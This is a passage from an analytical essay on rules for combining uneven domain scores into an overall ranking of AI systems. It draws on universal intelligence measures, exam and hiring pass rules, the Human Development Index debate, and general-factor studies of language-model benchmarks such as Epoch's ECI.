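On a single task, strength in one ability may not make up for weakness in another. For example, Zhou and colleagues predict that a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and the surplus in the third doesn't help. This all-or-nothing comparison is only approximate, and they recommend a trained statistical model for better predictions. Still, it suggests that the right way to combine abilities depends on the tasks. A sum is reasonable if most tasks need one ability each, because strength in one domain then adds successes regardless of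 the others. But if most tasks need several abilities at once, a weak domain makes the strong ones less useful.

### How finely to divide the list

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the ranking they produce can depend on where one domain ends and the next begins. Take A (10, 40) and B (30, 15) again, and split the first domain into two parts in which each system scores the same as before. A's arithmetic mean falls from 25 to 20 and B's rises from 22.5 to 25, so B now leads. Splitting the second domain instead puts A ahead by 30 to 20. This second split also changes the ranking by geometric mean, where B led before but A now leads by 25.2 to 18.9.

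The minimum stays at 10 for A and 15 for B under both splits, and would change only if the parts of a split domain scored differently. If B's 30 were an average of 50 and 10, splitting that domain would lower B's minimum from 15 to 10. A finer list can therefore reveal weaknesses that a broad domain hides, and it makes the all-domains threshold harder to pass.

Zhou and colleagues divided their own list in this way. They began with seven broad capabilities, split three of them to get eleven, then added knowledge and other demands to reach 18. Metacognition became three scales, so its share of an equal-weight average would have risen from one seventh in the original list to three elevenths in the list of eleven. The split does no harm in their own work because they report profiles, but anyone who averages their scales should know about it. The simplest repair is to divide a domain's old weight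 among its parts. The split then doesn't affect the average, but the old weight still needs a justification.

The weights matter more when different models lead in different subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of language models ranked in the opposite order on science questions than on art and sports questions. For those pairs, a test-maker can change which model ranks higher overall by adding science questions.

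Whether protein folding is a domain depends on what the list is for. Zhou and colleagues want dimensions that are general and conceptually distinct. Because specialities of knowledge are endless, they settle for four broad branches of scholarship plus everyday knowledge. By this standard, predicting protein structures is a task rather than a domain, since it is covered by natural science and some reasoning, and hardly any other task requires it. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection to lists based on human abilities also applies here. The essay on y-axes imagines a bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious, and a list drawn up by bats would presumably include biosonar.

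A list could include protein folding if it treated other narrow tasks the same way. Chess, weather forecasting, speech transcription and many others would then be domains too, and AlphaFold fails at all of them. On a list of a hundred equally weighted tasks, a specialist that scores 1 everywhere else needs more than 3,900 in its own task to beat a generalist that scores 40 throughout, compared with about 390 on the list of ten. Anyone who gives protein folding a tenth of the total weight must therefore think it matters far more than most narrow tasks. It may well, but the reason would have to be its value to medicine or science.

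### Weights from simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without a hand-picked list. They count every environment whose workings a computer program can describe. In each one, the system chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. They require the rewards in any environment to add up to no more than 1, which gives all environments a common range. The system's universal intelligence is

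Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the system can expect there. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

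Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter instead choose unequal weights based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer on an intelligence test to what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, systems that make the simpler guess will do better overall.

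The measure is essentially a weighted arithmetic mean, but it gives specialists low scores. In Legg and Hutter's example, Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess, so it ranks below a program that only keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation and takes that action nine times out of ten.

AlphaFold would probably score no better, because an environment for posing protein problems and grading the answers needs a long description and so gets a tiny weight. Environments involving letters or tax rules get tiny weights for the same reason, so a general assistant would have to earn much of its score by finding patterns in simple, abstract environments that have little to do with office work.

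Nobody can compute the universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

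The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can determine the ranking completely. Legg and Hutter had argued that the choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are powers of 2, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

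One of their examples is an environment where one choice of first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every system scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

They also show that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that works normally as long as the system behaves in that way, but gives no reward after the first deviation.

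A defender can reply that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer, and be imitated by one, with short programs. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the program that imitates the rigged machine has to contain the favoured behaviour. The proposal would therefore exclude a machine rigged this way for AlphaFold, which takes a long program to describe, but perhaps not one rigged for doing nothing. It also leaves open which ordinary computer to use.

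Another of their theorems implies that dominance, the one comparison that seemed to need no rule, requires a limited list of domains. If every computable environment counts as a domain, no system dominates any other, because whenever two systems behave differently, some environment rewards the first for the difference and punishes the second. A new assistant that beats the old one on every test anyone has run still loses in some environment that punishes its improvements.

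### Generality as a separate measurement

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring breadth separately from capability. It defines a system as fully general if it solves every problem up to some difficulty, however low.

Their method pools the problems and sorts them by difficulty, h. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Spread measures how far the successes depart from a clean pattern of solving everything up to one point and nothing beyond it, and generality is 1 divided by the spread:

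spread = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under the curve h × ψ(h)

Suppose each domain score for the three invented systems is the difficulty up to which the system solves everything in that domain, and each domain supplies the same number of problems at every difficulty. Capability then equals the arithmetic mean of the scores, and spread equals their standard deviation. The specialist and the even generalist still nearly tie on capability, at 40.9 and 40, but their spreads are very different, at 119.7 and zero. The spread of zero makes the generalist's generality infinite. The uneven model has a capability of 146 and a spread of 70.3.

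Generality alone is a poor test for AGI, because a system that scored only 1 in every domain would still have a spread of zero. The test would also need to require a minimum capability.

Because the method pools the problems, relabelling the domains does not change the result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show why this matters with two systems that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But each task consists of four smaller items, and when these are regrouped into four domains, the first system fails one domain entirely. Under their definition, the second system is more general because it handles the easy items consistently and its performance drops sharply as items get harder.

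Capability and generality can also diverge in real data. On letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 human participants. They solved some difficult series of the type they were built for but missed easy ones of other types. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03. It reached 0.92 in a study of object recognition by humans, monkeys and neural networks, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design may have produced the link.

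The method still depends on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs on classifying the same set of iris flowers, using two definitions of difficulty. The first counted how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belonged to another species. The second counted how many yes-or-no steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Under the first definition, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. Under the second, a linear discriminant (a simple statistical classifier) was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general.

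## What exams, hiring and the Human Development Index show about combining scores

Schools, employers and the United Nations combined uneven scores long before anyone tried to rank AI systems, and in several cases researchers later checked the effects of the chosen rule.

The terms for these rules come from psychology. Clyde Coombs and Robyn Dawes, writing separately in 1964, described ways of judging a person who has several scores. A conjunctive rule requires the person to reach a set mark on every score, which is the all-domains threshold. Under a disjunctive rule, one high score is enough, as when a football team signs a player just for his kicking. A compensatory rule adds or averages the scores. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) traces the conjunctive and disjunctive rules back to 1935 and adds a rule that requires meeting at least t of m criteria, which is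 the count threshold.

In 1970, most researchers assumed that people add up the evidence when they judge something with many attributes. That year, Hillel Einhorn replaced the sharp cut-offs of the conjunctive and disjunctive rules with smooth formulas so that he could fit them to people's decisions. The formulas fitted some of those decisions better than a sum did. His version of the conjunctive rule ranks people in the same order as a weighted geometric mean.

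### The same candidates under different pass rules

In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons performed eight simulated operations. Nine passed on their total score. The number stayed at nine when trainees also had to pass at least half of the operations, but only one trainee passed all eight. Fewer than a third of the trainees passed each of the two hardest operations, so under a rule requiring all eight, the result depends largely on those two. Thirteen trainees are too few to conclude much more from these results.

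In Dutch secondary schools, a pupil's final result combines coursework and school exams with national exams, and good school marks could once make up for poor national ones. In *Stricter exam requirements would lower pass rates substantially*, the Dutch statistics office, CBS, recalculated the 2006 results as if pupils had needed to pass Dutch, English and maths. Under that rule, the pass rate for native Dutch pupils drops from 90% to 67% in havo, the stream that prepares pupils for professional colleges, and from 94% to 75% in vwo, the stream that prepares them for university. Among pupils with a non-western foreign background, it drops from 78% to 52% in havo and from 83% to 61% in vwo.

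The government later adopted milder rules. From 2012 pupils needed an average of at least 5.5 out of 10 on the national exams, and from 2013 havo and vwo pupils could have no more than one final mark of 5 among the three core subjects. DutchNews.nl's *New school exam rules will cause 18,000 pupils to fail* (2011) reported that the schools' council expected 12,200 havo pupils to fail instead of 4,100. But a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, reported that the number of passes fell by only 0.9% in 2012 and that the pass rate rose by 1.6% in 2013. DutchNews.nl's *Exam results down slightly, but are not as bad as feared* (2012) put the 2012 fall at 1.8%. The ministry was judging its own reform, but the exam board also concluded that the candidates of those two years were more skilled than earlier ones. The forecast was wrong because it applied a new rule to pupils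 who had studied under the old one.

*Testing in Higher Education* estimated how many candidates get the wrong result, which pass rates don't show. It simulated students using the marks of three cohorts of first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. Each simulated student has a true score in every course, plus random error in each test. A decision counts as wrong if applying the same rule to the true scores would reverse it. The table averages the results over 144 settings, which differ in the number of tests, their reliability, how strongly they correlate and how many resits students may take.

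| Rule | Wrong decisions | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| 5.5 in every course | 24% | 31% | 21% |
| Average of 6.0 | 14% | 3% | 55% |
| 6.0 in every course | 17% | 37% | 14% |
| Average of 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% |
| 6.5 in every course | 10% | 42% | 7% |

At a pass mark of 5.5, averaging makes a quarter as many errors as the conjunctive rule, but at 6.5 it makes more than twice as many. Few students truly reach 6.5 in every course, so the conjunctive rule, which fails nearly everybody, is nearly always right, even though it wrongly fails 42% of the students who do reach it. At every pass mark, averaging passes more unqualified students and the conjunctive rule fails more qualified ones. *Een vergelijking van compensatoir en conjunctief toetsen in het hoger onderwijs* (2015), a Dutch comparison of the two approaches,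 likewise concludes that unreliable tests harm both and that they differ in which error is more common.

Rotterdam's own rule combines the two, requiring an average of at least 6.0 and no mark below 4.0. It wrongly fails 12% of qualified students and passes 41% of unqualified ones. All these figures measure precision, so they don't settle whether a strong course should make up for a weak one.

Yocarini, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2019), in *Allowing course compensation in higher education*, studied that second question by following students into a later course. Of 1,077 psychology students who had passed the first year, 38% had done so with a mark below 6.0 in Statistics I, which the second-year course Statistics II builds on directly. Low marks in Statistics I went with low marks in Statistics II among students with a low overall average, many compensated courses and many resits. A weakness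 hidden by an average can therefore reappear in later work that depends on the same skill, though here mainly among students who were weak in general.

### How measurement error accumulates

Suppose a candidate meets ten standards but has a 5% chance of failing each test through measurement error. If the errors are independent, her chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the all-domains threshold wrongly fails her about 40% of the time. Requiring only nine passes would fail her 8.6% of the time, and requiring eight would fail her 1.2% of the time. To reduce the all-domains threshold's error to 5%, the testers would have to cut the chance of a false failure on each test to about 0.5%.

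Averaging the scores makes a false failure much less likely. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large on every test, a 5% risk of wrongly failing each test means that her true score is 1.64 standard errors above the pass mark. Averaging ten tests divides the standard error by √10, so her true score is then 5.2 standard errors above the mark and the chance of a false failure is about one in ten million. But the average would also pass someone who truly falls far below one standard and exceeds the others.

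The 40% depends on independence. If the candidate simply has a bad day and fails everything or nothing, the risk stays at 5%. It also depends on how far above the mark she is. A candidate exactly at the mark on all ten has an even chance on each, so she passes all of them once in 1,024 attempts. The same would happen to an AI system that exactly matched the reference human in ten domains. (At least half of all people fall below the median on one or more abilities too.)

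Measurement error also biases the weakest-domain rule downward, because the lowest of ten measured scores tends to be one that error has lowered. If each test had a standard error of 5 points, the even generalist, whose true score is 40 in every domain, would average about 32 under this rule and about 48 under the best-domain rule. Testing more domains would widen the gap without any change in the system's abilities.

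In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and one practical test. All three tests were fairly reliable, but the study's statistical model estimated that only 36% of students who fail are truly below standard in at least one part. The model estimated that 2.3% of all students were below standard and predicted that 5.3% would fail, close to the seven (4.8%) who did.

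Heidelberg also allows two resits of each part, which makes its requirement to pass every part more lenient. If students come back with the same knowledge, the resits cut the risk of a competent student failing from 3.5% to 0.2%, but they also raise the share of unqualified students who eventually pass from 17% to 53%.

According to *Testing in Higher Education*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord proved in 1962 that a conjunctive rule is not the best one to apply to imperfect test scores, even if a qualified person must truly reach every mark. For example, if ability in algebra and ability in geometry usually go together, a student who misses the algebra mark by one point but excels at geometry was probably unlucky. A student with the same algebra score who barely passes geometry may well be below standard in algebra. Because the geometry score is evidence about algebra, the best rule lets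 a high score in one subject partly make up for a low score in the other.

### Hurdles and composites in hiring

The validity of a hiring method is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. In a 1998 review of personnel research, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated a validity of 0.51 for tests of general mental ability and 0.63 for a weighted combination of such a test and a structured interview. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimates to 0.31 for ability tests and 0.42 for structured interviews alone.

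A weighted composite requires every applicant to take every test. In multiple-hurdle selection, applicants must pass each test to take the next, so it selects the same people as a rule requiring a minimum score in every domain.

If two tests each have a validity of 0.4 and correlate at 0.3, their equally weighted composite has a validity of (0.4 + 0.4) / √(2 + 2 × 0.3), or 0.50. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution and the employer hires the top quarter on the composite, its hires perform on average 0.63 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Using the tests as hurdles, with the same minimum score on each and a quarter of applicants still passing, gives 0.59, and one test alone gives 0.51. The hurdles do slightly worse than the composite because they reject people with one excellent score and one just below the minimum.

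They are also cheaper, because only 45% of applicants pass the first hurdle. The employer can skip more than half of the second tests and keep 93% of the benefit, which is worthwhile if the second test is a day of interviews.

The composite wins in this example because the calculation assumes that performance depends on a weighted sum of the two abilities. It would be a poor guide for a job that can't be done without both. Yocarini and colleagues report an argument from the Dutch debate that in most professions an employee can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another, provided the weakness isn't too severe. That argument supports the mixed rule used in Rotterdam, which sets a low minimum for every subject and then averages the scores.

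### When one question needs two abilities

Test designers face the same choice within a single question. Item response models predict the chance that a person will answer a given question correctly. If a question draws on two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the compensatory model is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the strengths with which the question draws on each ability, and d sets how easy it is. The abilities enter as a sum, so more of one can replace any shortage of the other. The noncompensatory model multiplies two separate chances:

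P = 1 / (1 + e^−a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

Each ability now has its own difficulty, b₁ or b₂, and the person must succeed on both parts. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and the other constants are zero, a person with abilities of 0 and 0 has a 50% chance of success under the first model and 25% under the second. Someone with abilities of 3 and −3 still has a 50% chance under the first but only 4.5% under the second, and increasing θ₁ could not raise that above 4.7%.

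It can be very hard to tell from data which kind of model is right. Kohli and Jedidi tried to classify 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant, from seven characteristics of the cells. Among the rules that required a minimum number of the seven, "at least two" fitted best and "all seven" fitted worst. But an ordinary logistic regression, which is compensatory, fitted just as well as the best of these rules.

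For a tumour with low values on two important characteristics and high values on the other five, the regression gives a 0.2% chance of malignancy, while the "at least two" rule gives more than 50%. The sample contained no such tumour, because cancer alters several features of a cell at once. An evaluator who chooses a rule by checking that it fits systems with fairly even profiles has the same problem, since those systems provide little evidence about how the rule should score a jagged one.

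### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the United Nations Development Programme's yearly score for each country. It converts life expectancy, schooling and income to scales from 0 to 1, each between a lower and an upper bound, and then averages them. The index used the arithmetic mean until 2010 and has used the geometric mean since then (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

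The old HDI formula let a high score in one component offset a low score in another at a fixed rate. The new one penalises uneven scores, so it lowered the standing of countries with one very poor score. Sub-Saharan Africa's average fell from 64.1% of the world average under the old formula to 62.3% under the new one, according to NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Zimbabwe, whose income was close to the lower bound, ranked last of the 169 countries.

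Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to what the formula implied about the value of life. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, he calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. In Zimbabwe it was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of the average income, so a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have improved the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight countries. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, added that the new index's implied value for extra schooling was many times its economic return.

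Nobody had chosen a price of 51 cents. The price is a trade-off rate, which is different from the weight of one third that each component has. The OECD's 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange between the components, although the people who set them usually mean them as measures of importance. Under the geometric mean, the rate also depends on the scores, because a point counts for more where the score is lower. A country that scores 0.5 on life expectancy and 0.01 on income can make up for each point of life expectancy it loses with 0.02 points of income. With the same weights, the rate is one for one in a country that scores 0.9 on both.

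The income level that counts as zero also affects the result. Suppose the first country also scores 0.5 on schooling. Its arithmetic mean is 0.34 and its geometric mean is 0.14. If reducing the minimum income on the scale raised the country's income score from 0.01 to 0.05, the arithmetic mean would increase by 4% and the geometric mean by 71%. The World Bank blog's discussion of the index makes this point about Zimbabwe and argues that the minimum income was probably set too high.

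Francisco Rodríguez defended the new formula in the NYU article. He argued that the HDI's trade-offs shouldn't be read as prices, because the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and societies may value other things too. In his view, the very high dollar figures for a year of life in rich countries show only that extra income adds little to capabilities there. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez was inconsistent, because he dismissed the trade-offs as irrelevant but also called the old index deficient for keeping them constant.

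Ravallion has the stronger argument. A formula that ranks countries has trade-off rates whatever its designers meant it to measure, and a reader may ask whether those rates are plausible. Rodríguez's explanation works fairly well for rich countries, but the figure for Zimbabwe depends heavily on where the lower bound is set. Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with another index, but *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that indices of that type produce less sensible rankings than the HDI, even though their trade-offs are more sensible. An evaluator therefore has to check both the trade-offs and the rankings.

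### People and machines

A geometric mean of AI abilities also sets trade-off rates between them, which could be as odd as Zimbabwe's. Measurement error affects AI scores too, but testers can reduce it more than they can with students. A student learns from an exam and gets tired, whereas a tester can run the same model on the same questions many times. If the error comes only from chance variation between runs, averaging four runs halves it, and the qualified candidate's 40% risk of failing the all-domains threshold falls to about 0.5%. Keeping the best of four runs instead would have the same effect as Heidelberg's resits. Repeating the test also doesn't reduce errors that every run shares, such as those from a wrong answer key or a poor scoring method.

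AI developers would probably respond to stricter rules as the Dutch pupils did, since they decide what to train their models on. The Atari researchers worked on the hardest games once a high mean no longer satisfied them. A laboratory that must pass every domain will spend more on its weak ones, so today's scores may be a poor guide to how many systems would pass a year after a new rule is adopted.

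The case for compensation in exams and jobs depends more on facts about people. An employer can assume that an adult has certain basic abilities, but has to test a machine for them. Lord's argument also assumes that abilities are correlated. A student's high mark in geometry is evidence that a near miss in algebra was bad luck, but AlphaFold's success with proteins is not evidence that it can come close to writing a letter. How much compensation an AI test should allow therefore depends partly on how closely abilities are correlated across AI systems.

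## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

If a group of AI systems ranked in the same order in every domain, the choice of rule would hardly affect their overall ranking, because the same system would lead in all of them. The order changes less often between domains when abilities correlate more closely across systems, and most of these correlations are high among language models.

### The general factor

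In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, in nearly every set of mental tests. They study it with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could produce the correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If one factor explains everything the tests share, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in a broad set of tests.

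Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance. If n tests all correlate at r, that sum captures (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the total variance. With five tests, it captures 20% even when they are uncorrelated, and 90% when they correlate at about 0.88.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was the first paper to apply factor analysis to language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The researchers analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, found a mean correlation of 0.56, and settled on three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic prediction of text. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They found a mean correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, along with a smaller factor for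 reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

Newer studies report even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, taken from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for the first component and 7% for the next, but from only 19 models and five tests. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult academic knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five tests behind the 90% figure, so a slightly different selection might have given a much lower one. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies Zhou and colleagues' demand scales, argues that factor studies need tests covering nearly every relevant aspect of intelligence.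 Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests. The first component captures about half the variance in scores, and all its weights are positive. The second is only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Many models had not taken many of the tests, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

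A general factor doesn't prove that there is a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor also appears if the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large sample of them. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for AI. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

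If a system has one weak domain, general progress should fix it in the deep world, but in the contingent world someone has to pay to fix it. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. That spending isn't conclusive, since developers might buy data for one industry and find that it helps in others. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on and checking whether the results follow the general component, though outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on.

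### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the shared pattern to build its ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. It then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

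This lets Epoch compare models that have taken different tests. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2, and another took 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. Like Lord's argument about exams, the method treats a good result in mathematics as evidence about a coding test the model hasn't taken, which works only to the extent that the abilities correlate. The index is also compensatory, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

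Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In November 2026, the successors of the first two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places and were roughly level.

A two-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, according to Epoch AI's table of scores. Two models' errors can partly cancel when both were tested on the same benchmarks, so the gap between them may be more certain than you would expect from their separate intervals. But Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change a model's score even when its own results haven't changed.

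Epoch calculates separate indices for some domains on the same scale as the overall ECI. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. It scores 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The most capable models have advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

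### Old models and new ones

Most of the variation in these data is between generations of models. GPT-4 had an ECI of 126 in March 2023, 40 points below GPT-6 Astra, and a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for this reason, and that current models differ on some tests that look closely related.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's score in any domain is the sum of a general part, which is the same in every domain, and a specific part. The parts are independent and normally distributed, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 3 points. In a sample that covers several years, the general parts might have a standard deviation of 15 points. Scores in two domains would then correlate at 15² / (15² + 3²), or 0.96, and would rank 9% of model pairs in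 opposite orders. Among one season's leading models, the general parts might have a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation would then be 0.31, and the two domains would rank about 40% of pairs in opposite orders.

The general factor therefore settles comparisons that were already easy to make without a rule for combining abilities. People usually want to rank this year's best models, and the rule and the choice of tests still matter a great deal for those rankings.

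The samples are also narrow because nearly all the models in them are language models that learned from overlapping collections of text. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. AlphaFold can't take the tests, and Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks, so AlphaFold has no ECI rather than a low one.

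Entering zeros for AlphaFold wouldn't help, because scoring far below the other systems on every language test would raise the correlations among those tests and make the general factor look stronger. On a new test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold would score highest and the language models near the bottom, so that test would correlate negatively with all the others.

A sample of only specialists would show no positive manifold. Suppose ten specialists take ten tests, and each scores 100 on its own test and zero on the rest. Any two tests then correlate at −1/9. The high correlations between tests among language models thus come from a group of similar products, and are of little use for comparing one of them with AlphaFold.

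Correlations also don't show how AI systems compare with people, so even perfectly correlated abilities would leave open whether a system counts as AGI. Adding 50 points to every model's score on one test, for example, leaves all its correlations unchanged. Suppose three models score 150, 160 and 170 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in spatial perception, with the reference human at 100 in both. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, and every power mean ranks the models in the same order. But if AGI requires a combined score of 100, the best model qualifies under the arithmetic mean (105) but not under the geometric mean (82) or the minimum (40).

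### An average with changing parts

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total. The table shows the weights in version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, as given in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
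|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) 15%, AutomationBench-AA (office software) 5%, GDP.pdf (long documents) 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (physics) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and not guessing) 15%, HLE-Diamond (hard questions in many subjects) 10% |

Several of the tests being averaged use stricter rules to score each task. On GDP.pdf, a model must meet all of a task's criteria to pass it. On AutomationBench-AA, a single forbidden action reduces the task's score to zero, as does failing any essential check on FrontierCode. One weakness can therefore fail a whole task, but averaging lets strong results elsewhere make up for it.

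A test's influence on the ranking depends on how its scores are scaled and how much they differ between models, as well as on its official weight. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An extra 100 rating points therefore add 5 points to the test score and 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect while leaving the official weight at 15%. Two models also end up further apart on the index if they differ by 20 points on a test worth 5% than if they differ by two points on a test worth 15%.

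An average can also hide an uneven profile. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general abilities, for an overall score of 26.0. A model with 26 in all four categories would tie with it on the index. Under the geometric mean, Mistral Large 4 would score only 23.7 and rank below that model.

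Artificial Analysis often replaces tests, partly because the best models master them. A test on which every leading model scores 95% adds about the same amount to each total, so it doesn't help rank them. But each replacement changes which abilities count, so the ranking can change even if the models don't. Aigazine reported that on version 3.0, in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place with 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped tests of academic knowledge, competition mathematics and programming puzzles, and added tests of professional work, factual recall and physics research. On that version, GPT-5.2 led with 51, Opus 4.5 was second with 49, and Gemini 3 Pro was third with 48.

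The same thing happened in September. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that most published comparisons had Fable 5.1 beating Astra by 66 to 61 because they used an outdated version of the index. On the current version, both scored 53. Anyone who read the scores from the two versions as one series would also have wrongly concluded that both models had become much worse.

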